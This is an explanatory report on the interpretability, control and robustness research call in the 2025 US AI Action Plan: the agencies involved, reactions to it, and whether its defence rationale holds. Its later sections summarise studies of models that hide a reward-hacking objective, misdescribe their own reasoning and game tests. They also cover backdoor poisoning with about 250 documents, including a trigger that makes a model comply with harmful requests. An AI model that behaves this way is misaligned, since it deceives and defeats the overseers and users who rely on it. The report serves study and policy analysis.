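# Interpretability and robustness research in the 2025 US AI Action Plan: the call, its defence rationale and what followed

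## The plan, the three agencies and how federal research gets funded

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan covers artificial intelligence (AI) from data centres and electricity supply to exports, job training and military use. In one short passage on research, the White House recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, lead a new program on three problems: how to understand what happens inside an AI system, how to keep the system doing what people want, and how to stop an opponent from fooling it. Two civilian bodies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would work with DARPA.

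After a White House document calls for research, Congress still has to supply money, an agency has to design a program, and researchers have to win awards and do the work.

### Where the plan came from

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave his assistant for science and technology, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and his assistant for national security affairs 180 days to write an action plan for sustaining US "global AI dominance". By July, Michael Kratsios, who also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), held the first post, David Sacks the second, and Marco Rubio, who is also Secretary of State, the third. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research centre CSET,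 lists all three as the plan's authors. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* credits most of the staff drafting to Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP. OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had asked for comments, and more than 10,000 people and organisations sent them.

The document has three parts, which the White House calls pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. CSET counted 15, 8 and 7 subsections in them, respectively. Each subsection opens with a paragraph or two of argument and ends with a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions", most addressed to particular agencies. The passage on interpretability, control and robustness is the tenth subsection of the first pillar, just before one on evaluating AI systems.

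### What force it has

The plan is a policy roadmap without the force of law, as Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, pointed out in *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025). In the introduction, the White House says its objective is to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver" (reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025, with comments from the think tank's researchers). On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three executive orders that turned parts of it into instructions, but none covered interpretability research. The orders dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the AI systems the government buys.

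The plan did not give it any money either, because only Congress can appropriate federal funds, that is, grant an agency the authority to spend. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a launch-day post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball described the actions as steps that agencies could take "with existing funding and statutory authorities". An agency head who wants to follow a recommendation must therefore either take the money from something else in the current budget or ask for it in the next one. DARPA lists the President's request for the agency in fiscal year 2027 as $5.039 billion, but Congress can raise, cut or ignore such a request.

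The plan also sets almost no deadlines. Stanford HAI found no implementation timeline for any of the 103 actions it counted, and no lead agency for about a third of them. The nearest thing to a timetable in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy of the three pillars, is a recommendation that CAISI host meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year. Ball wrote of progress over "the coming 1-3 years", which would run to the middle of 2028, but that was his description and no agency has to meet it. The proposed research program is somewhat better specified than many of the other actions because the White House named DARPA to lead it, but it had no start date or budget.

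Stanford HAI listed "AI interpretability and robustness programs" among the proposals with an uncertain future. The Federation of American Scientists, writing at a time of deep cuts to budgets and personnel, called the whole plan aspirational unless funding, staff and clear timelines followed.

In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit with a cut-off of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center judged that the administration had completed a public output for 7 of the 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on 9, and the Center could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. Counting published documents as progress, about three in five recommendations had advanced. Most of the evidence consisted of guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals and program announcements, and the record was strongest where a department could satisfy a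 recommendation by publishing a document. This kind of scoring is poorly suited to research programs, because the paperwork comes first and the research may take years.

### What DARPA, NSF and CAISI can each do

DARPA dates from 1958 and belongs to the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. It pays other people to do research. Its program managers conceive, plan and oversee that research and typically stay for less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. In the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a former manager compared the job with a professor's. Where a professor writes a grant proposal, then hires and supervises doctoral students, a program manager writes a "meta-grant proposal", the call to which researchers respond, then contracts with research groups around the world and manages them.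 The manager checks that the groups make progress, have what they need and cooperate, and only very occasionally does technical work.

This arrangement relies heavily on the judgement of one person, who may leave before the results of the program they designed come in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a briefing for members of Congress, associates the arrangement with a tolerance for failure and with special hiring and contracting powers, which have helped the agency work with people who might otherwise avoid the Defense Department.

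NSF is a civilian agency where university scientists usually look for funding. It relies on merit review, in which researchers submit proposals, other experts in the field assess them, and NSF staff use those assessments to decide what to fund. An NSF proposal usually starts from a question that a researcher wants to answer, while a DARPA manager often starts from a capability that the military lacks. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NSF to fund AI research and education.

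NSF also provides researchers with computing power and data through the National AI Research Resource, which it launched as a pilot in 2024. By NSF's count, the pilot has supported more than 600 research teams. This support is particularly useful for interpretability research, because a university group cannot study the inner workings of a large model without its weights (the numbers the model acquired in training) and enough computers to run it.

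CAISI measures and tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and reorganised it in June 2025. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing that January, lists the six jobs that Lutnick gave it:

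- act as industry's main contact in government for AI testing and research;
- run unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems;
- coordinate evaluation methods with other agencies;
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies;
- work with NIST on guidelines, best practices and international standards.

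Awarding research grants is not on the list. CAISI can offer a research program a way to tell whether a new method works, and contacts at the companies that build the most capable models. It has some experience with evaluation. The Wilson Center cites its published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, though the auditors found no public record of how other agencies use the findings.

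### Interpretability, control and robustness

The House Science Committee's paper briefly defines the three research areas. Interpretability is "understanding how AI systems work", AI control is "ensuring AI systems remain in human control", and robustness is the ability to withstand attacks from adversaries. A hypothetical model that labels vehicles in aerial photographs can illustrate all three.

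Suppose the model labels an ordinary lorry as a missile launcher, without giving a reason. A researcher covers parts of the photograph one at a time and finds that the label changes only when she covers the sand around the lorry. Nearly all the launchers in the training pictures stood in a desert. She might then look inside the model for values that rise and fall with the amount of sand, to confirm that they cause the label. This is interpretability research, and it lets her predict that the model will probably also miss a real launcher in a forest.

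Control becomes a problem when the model can act. A model that steers a drone's camera, with the goal of finding as many launchers as it can, may come to label every lorry a launcher because that raises the count. The operator wanted real launchers, but the stated goal did not specify this. AI Forge, the program that DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026 to take up the plan's three areas, uses "AI control" for techniques that make systems reliably carry out human intent, which covers this failure. The committee's wording suggests a slightly different meaning, under which a drone that comes home whenever the operator orders it to is still under human control, however bad its labels are. Some AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly again, for safeguards that hold even if a model is working against the people who run it.

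Adversarial robustness concerns errors that an opponent causes deliberately, rather than those caused by conditions such as fog. An enemy might paint a pattern on the roof of a launcher that makes the model label it a bus, or slip mislabelled photographs into the training data months earlier. Researchers often define robustness precisely by limiting what the attacker can change, for example to at most 1 per cent of the pixels in a picture. The model is robust on that picture if no change within the limit alters the label. This is hard to prove, because even if a tester tries a thousand changes and none alters the label, an untested one still might.

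Progress on one of these problems need not bring progress on the others. A researcher may understand why a painted roof fools the model and still not know how to prevent it.

### From recommendation to result

Several steps separate the White House's recommendation from a working method, and press releases tend not to distinguish them clearly. Each step is usually evidence of less progress than the announcement implies.

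| Step | What happens | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The White House proposes an action to an agency | The administration favours the work | Whether any agency will start it or pay for it |
| Workshop | Officials and researchers meet to define the problem | The agency is giving the subject staff time | Whether a program will follow |
| Request for information | The agency asks outsiders for views or capabilities and pays nothing for them | The agency is exploring a program | Whether it has a budget |
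| Solicitation | The agency calls for abstracts or proposals that can lead to an award | The agency has rules for applicants and is open to funding work | Whether it will fund anyone, and how much it will spend |
| Selection | The agency, or a body acting for it, chooses among the applicants | Some proposals met the standard | Whether the two sides will agree on terms |
| Award | The parties enter into a contract, grant or other agreement | A particular team has a funded project | How much of the announced total will reach the team |
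| Obligation | The agency makes a binding commitment to spend a set sum | The government has committed real money | Whether the research will succeed |
| Result | The team produces a finding, a method or a tool | There is something for others to examine | Whether it works outside the laboratory and whether anyone adopts it |

The order can vary. A workshop may come after a request for information, and an agency may skip either. An agency often makes an award and obligates money on the same day, but the two amounts can differ a good deal. On a three-year award of $3 million, for example, it might obligate $1 million at the start and add the rest only if the work goes well and Congress keeps funding it.

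DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information on AI Forge, and said they validated an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. The responses show that many universities would like to take part, but replying takes a research group little effort, and most groups will show interest in a possible new source of money. The number of responses doesn't indicate how much DARPA will spend or how good the research will be.

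Some solicitations belong to a specific program with its own budget, while others are standing calls for ideas. DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, for example, invites "revolutionary research ideas" on topics that its current programs do not cover, and advises applicants to talk to a program manager first. Such a call does not show that the agency has a program on any particular subject. The amount of funding can also change after a call is published. NSF first offered up to $100 million for the automated "cloud laboratories" that the plan also recommends. By August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, it had announced a $400 million network, with $380 million coming from NSF itself. An agency can just as easily spend less than the maximum stated in its call.

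Being selected also does not always mean that an agreement is in place. Under the plan's infrastructure pillar, the government picked the company Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre in South Carolina, but the Wilson Center noted that this was neither a final lease nor a completed project. Similarly, a research team that has won a competition may not yet have signed an agreement.

Public records may not show every award, particularly from a defence agency, because some work may be classified and an award can take time to appear in a spending database. A search that finds no award therefore doesn't prove that none was made.

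## What the plan says about interpretability and robustness

The Action Plan's passage on interpretability, control and robustness runs from page 9 to the top of page 10. It is about 200 words long, with five sentences of argument followed by three recommended actions.

### The diagnosis

The White House focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and especially on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. It says technologists know in outline how LLMs work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. That makes it hard to predict how a given system will behave, and therefore difficult to use advanced AI in defence, national security and other work "where lives are at stake". The White House concludes that fundamental breakthroughs on these problems would let the United States make fuller use of AI in national security.

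Suppose an officer asks an LLM to choose between two roads for a supply convoy, and it picks the northern one. An engineer can look up every number in the model and repeat the calculation, but there may be billions of them, and none has a label such as "risk of ambush". In conventional software, she could usually trace the choice to a rule that a programmer wrote. With the LLM, she can't easily tell whether the danger on the southern road affected the answer or whether the model just picks whichever road the question mentions first, so she doesn't know what it will do when the officer asks about two other roads.

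The plan describes the problem cautiously, saying that technologists "often" cannot explain an output and that this "can" make prediction hard. The purpose of the research is to let the government use AI in more places, and the passage does not suggest that the armed forces should wait for the research to succeed before they use AI. Three pages later, the White House urges the Defense Department to list tasks it could automate and, once the automation works, to switch to it permanently as soon as practicable.

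Most of the argument concerns interpretability. The five sentences contain nothing about an enemy who deliberately misleads a model, or about a model that pursues something other than what its operator wanted. Either could make a system unpredictable in combat, so the argument could extend to robustness and control, but the White House doesn't make that connection. It also doesn't define interpretability, robustness or control.

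### The three recommended actions

| Action | Verb | Bodies named | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology development program on interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness | "Launch" | DARPA, CAISI, NSF | DARPA |
| Priority for fundamental advances in the three areas in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan | "Prioritize" | None in this passage | OSTP, according to an earlier subsection |
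| A hackathon initiative to test AI systems | "Should coordinate" | The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF and "academic partners" | Nobody named |

The White House gave no sum of money, date, measure of success or responsible official for any of the three.

"Launch" is one of the plan's firmer verbs. Elsewhere the White House uses weaker ones, asking agencies to "explore" a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal land and to "consider" a guideline on detecting deepfakes. It also makes firmer recommendations, such as a mandate that agencies give employees access to language models wherever their work could benefit.

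The passage's heading begins with "Invest", but none of the three actions mentions investment. In nearby subsections, the White House asks agencies to invest in automated laboratories and in testbeds for AI systems, but it doesn't say how much there either. DARPA could therefore follow the recommendation by launching a very small program.

The White House calls for CAISI and NSF to collaborate with DARPA, but doesn't say whether they should contribute money, staff, tests or expert reviewers. It also doesn't say how DARPA should divide its effort among the three research areas. It could have set a simple measure of success, such as a method that predicts a model's failures in a test that CAISI runs.

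The second action concerns a strategic plan that guides federal spending on AI research but doesn't provide any money. OSTP had already asked for public comment on it on 29 April 2025, according to the law-firm client alert *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, published by Mondaq. In the subsection just before the interpretability passage, the White House also wants the strategic plan to give priority to research on new ways of making AI more capable, but it doesn't rank the two priorities. An agency with a limited research budget could therefore fund work on capabilities but not interpretability and still cite the Action Plan in support.

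Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* compares the hackathon to "Hack the Pentagon", a competition held in the last year of the Obama administration. With it, the Defense Department began inviting outside experts to attack its computer systems and report the weaknesses they found. The AI version would draw its participants from American universities and have them test for transparency, effectiveness and "use control" as well as security vulnerabilities. In nuclear weapons policy, "use control" refers to measures against unauthorised use, but the White House doesn't explain what it means for AI. It also doesn't say whose AI systems the participants would test, though a company's chatbot and a military targeting system would need very different rules on access and secrecy. Five federal bodies are named as coordinators and none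 is in charge, so each can wait for another to start.

### What commenters had asked for

OSTP asked for ideas in February 2025, with a deadline of 15 March. The online policy journal Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks among those who replied. A few submissions closely resemble the passage, though in different respects.

The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank on innovation policy, came closest to the defence argument. It wrote that reliability problems were holding up the military's use of AI. Current systems, it said, did not show how they reached decisions, behaved unexpectedly in new environments, and had software and hardware weaknesses that a sophisticated enemy could exploit. The Institute also explained why the government should pay for the research, which the White House didn't do in its passage. It said companies were spending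 enormous sums on AI but concentrated on commercial applications and gave less attention to interpretability, robustness and security.

The Institute wanted an interpretability project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, and suggested that defence agencies coordinate it. The military had reason to be interested because it needed reliable models of its own and wanted to understand what an adversary's systems could do. Defence and intelligence agencies would first write down what kind of interpretability they needed from a model. The government could then offer prizes for new techniques, or promise in advance to buy any solution that met its criteria. The Institute named DARPA only outside its interpretability proposal, as a possible organiser of a prize for tamper-resistant chip enclosures and as a partner of NSF in a project to prove mathematically that software has no bugs.

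The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership* called for a national initiative on "explainability", a term that overlaps with interpretability. DARPA would lead the research, NIST would develop standards and benchmarks, and NSF would fund university researchers. The White House chose almost the same agencies for the plan's first action: DARPA, NSF and NIST's CAISI.

The Federation went further than the White House on how to carry out the work. It wanted an executive order to start the initiative, OSTP to coordinate it, the Energy Department to contribute computing power, and the administration to ask Congress for several years of funding. It also proposed "common tasks", in which research groups compete on standard problems with shared data so that others can compare their methods. The Federation pointed out that DARPA could build on its experience running a program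 called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021.

The second action has a precedent in the *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit. The institute asked OSTP to include critical AI security technologies in the next national R&D strategic plan. It also asked for roadmaps with benchmarks, timelines, required resources and each party's responsibilities, most of which the White House left out. Its research priorities differed somewhat from the Action Plan's and included hardware security, evaluation methods, the behaviour of interacting AI agents, and how LLMs learn and reason. It proposed explainability separately, as a subject for new research centres at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

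The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) also called for breakthroughs in what it termed the science of AI reliability. Its reasoning was mainly economic: businesses would not fully adopt AI until it could reliably avoid major errors. The group did not propose a DARPA program, but wanted the government to fund the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to attract technical talent and help the country take the lead in the field.

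In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) raised a different concern, that the American AI industry was falling behind foreign competitors because it blocked the access to models' computations that interpretability researchers need. They argued that a country would come to dominate AI by learning how to interpret it. The White House doesn't mention access in its interpretability passage, but elsewhere in the plan it supports models whose weights anyone can download, partly because academics need them for rigorous experiments. It also proposes that technology companies give researchers more access to private models.

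Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, submitted its proposals on 6 March. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company wanted government testing of models for national security risks and tighter controls on chip exports. A forum summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, lists four other areas: AI laboratory security, energy, government use of AI, and the monitoring of economic effects. Interpretability was not one of the six areas, although Anthropic researches it.

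OSTP had received proposals for a defence-led interpretability effort, and for one with DARPA in the lead, about four months before the White House published the plan, but these resemblances do not establish that any submission influenced the wording. The White House credits no commenter in the passage, which has no footnotes. That doesn't rule out influence, because the Institute for Progress and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy both said in their submissions that the government could reuse the contents without attribution. Officials may also have thought of DARPA on their own, given its earlier program on the subject.

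### Reactions in July 2025

Most commenters welcomed the passage. Anthropic, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, commended the administration for prioritising all three research areas, which the company considered necessary for dealing with powerful AI systems. Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommended actions that explicitly mention the Defense Department and singled out the DARPA program as particularly interesting.

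In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Brandie Nonnecke, the group's senior policy director, presented a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. That reading is generous, since the subject gets one of the plan's 30 subsections and no funding is attached.

In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Federation of American Scientists called the plan's attention to interpretability a promising step. It claimed that some of the plan's other proposals, such as those on scientific datasets and materials discovery, echoed ideas it had published, but it did not claim this about the DARPA program.

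In a separate memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists recommended research investment, research agreements between interpretability experts and government agencies, and a preference for interpretable AI in federal purchasing. The purchasing preference would give companies a commercial reason to apply what researchers discovered. The White House's three actions would give companies no particular reason to adopt a good method, even if DARPA developed one.

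In *IAPS Researchers React*, Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the DARPA program and the inclusion of this research in the strategic plan. He hoped that agencies would add other security and reliability topics, especially ones that industry neglects, such as interactions between multiple agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

The plan's diagnosis is about explaining the output of a single model, but some problems arise only when models interact. For example, two agents might order spare parts for neighbouring bases, each raising its order when it detects the other buying more, in case of a shortage. Both behave sensibly in separate tests, but together they can push each other's orders up until the warehouse is empty. A researcher who studied only one model at a time might understand it well and still not foresee this. The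 plan does not exclude research on such interactions, since DARPA could treat them as a control problem.

O'Brien and his colleague Oliver Guest were also concerned about AI systems that operate outside any human's control. They thought the plan's focus on competition with China played down this danger, which could threaten both countries. They suggested that the two governments might agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to control, such as the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language.

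*America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, called the recommendations modest given the risks and said the partnership between DARPA, CAISI and NSF lacked urgency and scale. The think tank is generally friendly to business and had praised the plan's efforts to cut red tape, but it argued that if the government speeds up the deployment of AI, it must also speed up research into how AI works. The Institute wanted a dedicated national effort centred on interpretability.

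The AI newsletter Transformer was on the whole pleasantly surprised by the plan. But its article *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* pointed out that nobody knew how much the government would invest in interpretability and robustness, and said the promise might turn out to be "little more than lip service". One interviewee called the plan a missed opportunity to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Insurance Journal (2025), a trade publication, wrote that the White House had identified part of the "black box" problem, in which people see what goes into a model and what comes out but not what happens in between. It complained that the White House had not considered how much worse the problem might become with AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

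Supporters of the plan can reply that a strategy document is supposed to leave the details to agencies. On the day the plan was released, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on executive orders and on what agencies did with it. If White House staff had set the methods and milestones in July 2025, they would have been doing the job of DARPA's program managers with less technical knowledge, and might have tied the program to techniques that soon went out of date. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also treated the choice of research priorities as a question for the agencies, although it expected them to have less money and fewer staff to answer it.

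This is a good defence of the missing technical detail, but it is weaker for the missing commitments. The White House could have set a deadline for DARPA to present a program, or named an official responsible for it, without constraining the science. In the next subsection, it set a minimum frequency for CAISI's meetings on evaluation. Elsewhere in the plan, it gave several tasks to the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's annual budget request, but it did not ask that office to include the DARPA program in the next request.

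## Does the defence argument hold?

The White House's case for the research program is short enough to write out as a chain of four steps:

1. Nobody can fully explain why a frontier model produces a particular output.
2. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict what the model will do.
3. Without a prediction, it is hard to use the model where lives are at stake.
4. The government should therefore invest in research on interpretability, control and robustness.

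The last step also depends on two assumptions that the White House left out. The research must be able to produce better predictions or safer systems, and there must be some reason the companies that sell the models won't do enough of it themselves.

### Explanation and prediction

Few researchers would dispute that frontier models are poorly understood. It is less clear that this makes them unpredictable, because people often predict things they can't explain. An army handler who has watched a dog do hundreds of practice searches for explosives has a good idea of how often it misses, although she can't say how its nose tells one chemical from another. A tester can similarly estimate how often a language model fails by giving it many tasks and counting the errors.

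The handler has some advantages over the tester, though. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years, and a new dog tends to fail in much the same ways as earlier ones, while a new model may fail in ways that none of its predecessors did. An enemy also can't copy the dog exactly and try a million smells on it, but an enemy who gets hold of the same model, or a similar one, can look for its weaknesses in private.

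An explanation of one answer doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of the next either. Suppose the engineer in the convoy example establishes that the model picked the northern road because the question mentioned it first. She can use that to predict other answers only if the model also tends to pick the first option mentioned in other questions, and she would have to test whether it does.

A narrower version of the White House's claim is easier to defend, namely that a model's past performance is a poor guide to what it will do in a new situation, and that understanding how it works might be a better one. Models can behave unexpectedly even on familiar office tasks. Breaking Defense linked the plan's passage to language models' tendency to "hallucinate", or produce falsehoods at unpredictable moments. It also mentioned a Marine Corps field manual that warns about trusting such models even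 when the stakes are lower.

### What 3,000 trials can show

Suppose the Defense Department wants evidence, from tests alone, that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A model that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses on average doesn't meet that standard, but it has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. The chance drops below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials. A tester who runs about 3,000 trials and sees no failure can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

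The 95 per cent means that a model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test. The number of trials needed rises in proportion as the standard gets tighter, and allowing for a single failure raises it by more than half.

| Claim to support with 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
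| Fails less than once in 100 uses | About 300 | About 470 |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 uses | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| Fails less than once in 1,000,000 uses | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

A laboratory can put 3,000 questions to a language model in an afternoon, although people may need weeks to write realistic questions and judge the answers. Flying a drone 3,000 times is much more expensive. In both cases, the calculation only works if the trials resemble the mission, which is difficult to achieve for war.

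Suppose a tester tries the hypothetical vehicle-labelling model, which has learned to associate missile launchers with sand, on 3,000 aerial photographs, 30 of which show forests. If the model gets one forest photograph in 20 wrong and makes no other mistakes, it has about a 21 per cent chance of passing the test without an error. The tester's arithmetic is correct, but it applies only where the mix of scenes matches her photographs. If a unit takes the model to a forested country, the model will fail 50 times as often as the limit of one in 1,000 allows.

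The trials can also be less independent than they look. If 100 drones use the same model and morning fog makes one of them mistake a lorry for a launcher, the others will probably make the same mistake that morning. Human observers would make mistakes too, but they would be less likely to all make the same one at once.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in defence and intelligence, defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". By these definitions, 3,000 trials without a failure are good evidence of reliability in the conditions the tester chose, but weak evidence of robustness.

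An enemy makes the problem worse because he can choose the conditions. Suppose one photograph in a million fools the model. A tester running 3,000 random trials has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. But if the enemy finds a paint pattern that produces such a photograph, he can paint every launcher he owns with it. The model's failure rate on those launchers then rises from one in a million to nearly 100 per cent, although the model hasn't changed.

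A model may even behave differently because it is being tested. DARPA warned in *AI Forge*, a guide to research topics for its program of the same name, that today's benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world, partly because capable agents can learn to recognise a test environment and game it. Three thousand trials would then show how the agent behaves when it has recognised a test.

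Knowledge of the model's mechanisms could help the tester choose what to test. Once she knows that the vehicle model relies on sand, for example, she can run her next thousand trials on photographs of forests. Such knowledge might also let her apply results from one setting to another. Engineers know how load produces stress in a bridge, so they can test it with a very heavy lorry instead of every vehicle that might cross it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model. Even if somebody did, the tester would still need some trials, because her account of the mechanism might be wrong or incomplete.

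Repeated testing also becomes impractical when an agency uses many models. In NSPM-11, the White House gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. An agency that used five suppliers' models for ten different tasks would need 150,000 trials in total to support the one-in-1,000 claim for every combination of model and task. Strictly, it would also have to repeat a model's trials whenever the supplier replaced that model. A method that could show which parts of the new model worked as before would avoid much of this testing.

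### Can researchers predict a model from the inside?

Three studies released in early 2025, a few months before the White House published the plan, give some idea of what interpretability methods could already do.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Because the model calculates with unlabelled numbers, they trained a substitute that imitates parts of the calculation using "features", units that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

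The researchers tested their explanation by using it to predict what would happen if they changed something inside the model, and the prediction was correct. But their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and military testers can't limit missions to the cases it can explain. The researchers also said that even their successful cases captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

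The study also gives a reason not to rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer. The model added 36 and 59 through two parallel routes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When it was asked how it had done this, its answer described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. An officer who asks a model why it chose the northern road may also get a tidy but inaccurate explanation.

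In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to a safety inspection. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal values and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

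This is encouraging, because an inspector who knows a model's objective can predict its behaviour in situations she hasn't tried. But the successful teams used a mixture of interpretability tools, searches of the training data and well-chosen questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the interpretability tools were essential. The teams were also looking for a deliberately planted fault. An inspector of a commercial model wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and the supplier might not let her see the training data.

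The most discouraging of the three results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder is a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable features. The researchers tested whether these features help with the practical task of training a probe, a simple detector that recognises something in a text from the activity it causes inside a model. They used 113 labelled datasets and made the task hard in realistic ways, such as providing few examples, mislabelling some of them, or testing the probes on texts unlike those in their training. Probes trained on the features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement over simpler probes that read the raw activity.

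The simpler detectors often predicted well without giving a readable account of the model. This matters for the defence argument because the White House treats prediction and explanation as one thing. An army that wanted warnings of bad answers might do better with such a detector than with an explanation, but it would have to test the detector too, and the detector could fail when conditions change.

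The Federation of American Scientists' memo on interpretability likens the field to an MRI scan for AI. Doctors can read a scan because they have followed large numbers of patients and know which shadows turned out to be tumours. Interpretability researchers have far fewer follow-up studies in which someone looks inside a model, predicts how it will fail in use, and later checks the prediction against the failures.

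DARPA took a similar view after the plan came out. In its guide, which drew on a January 2026 workshop, DARPA wrote that many current methods provide "only correlational insight", meaning they show which part of an input or a model was involved in a decision, but not that it caused the decision. It added that the methods "do not currently scale" and that automating them risked producing fluent explanations that were not faithful to the model. DARPA was inviting universities to work on these problems, so it had no reason to play them down, but the 2025 studies support its assessment. Researchers can explain some outputs and, in the laboratory, predict the effects of some changes. None of the three studies shows that an operator could use such methods to forecast a model's failures on a mission.

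### Poisoned data and attackers who adapt

The case for robustness research rests on different evidence. An attacker can add documents to a model's training data that teach it a hidden response, called a backdoor, to a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. Companies train language models on enormous quantities of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they learn from more text. Poisoning even 0.1 per cent of a training set of 260 billion tokens (word fragments) would take 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave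 the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and some with different amounts of clean text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, and the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made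 little difference.

The 3,000-trial test is almost useless against a backdoor of this kind. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could run 3 million trials without ever typing it, and the model would appear normal in all of them.

The experiment falls short of a working attack on a military system. The largest model was small compared with commercial frontier models, and gibberish is easy to teach. An attacker who wanted a model to overlook one country's launchers might need many more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the extensive further training that companies do before release. In a related experiment, they found that continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The study is therefore better evidence that a model's size offers no protection than that 250 web pages could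 sabotage the models the armed forces use.

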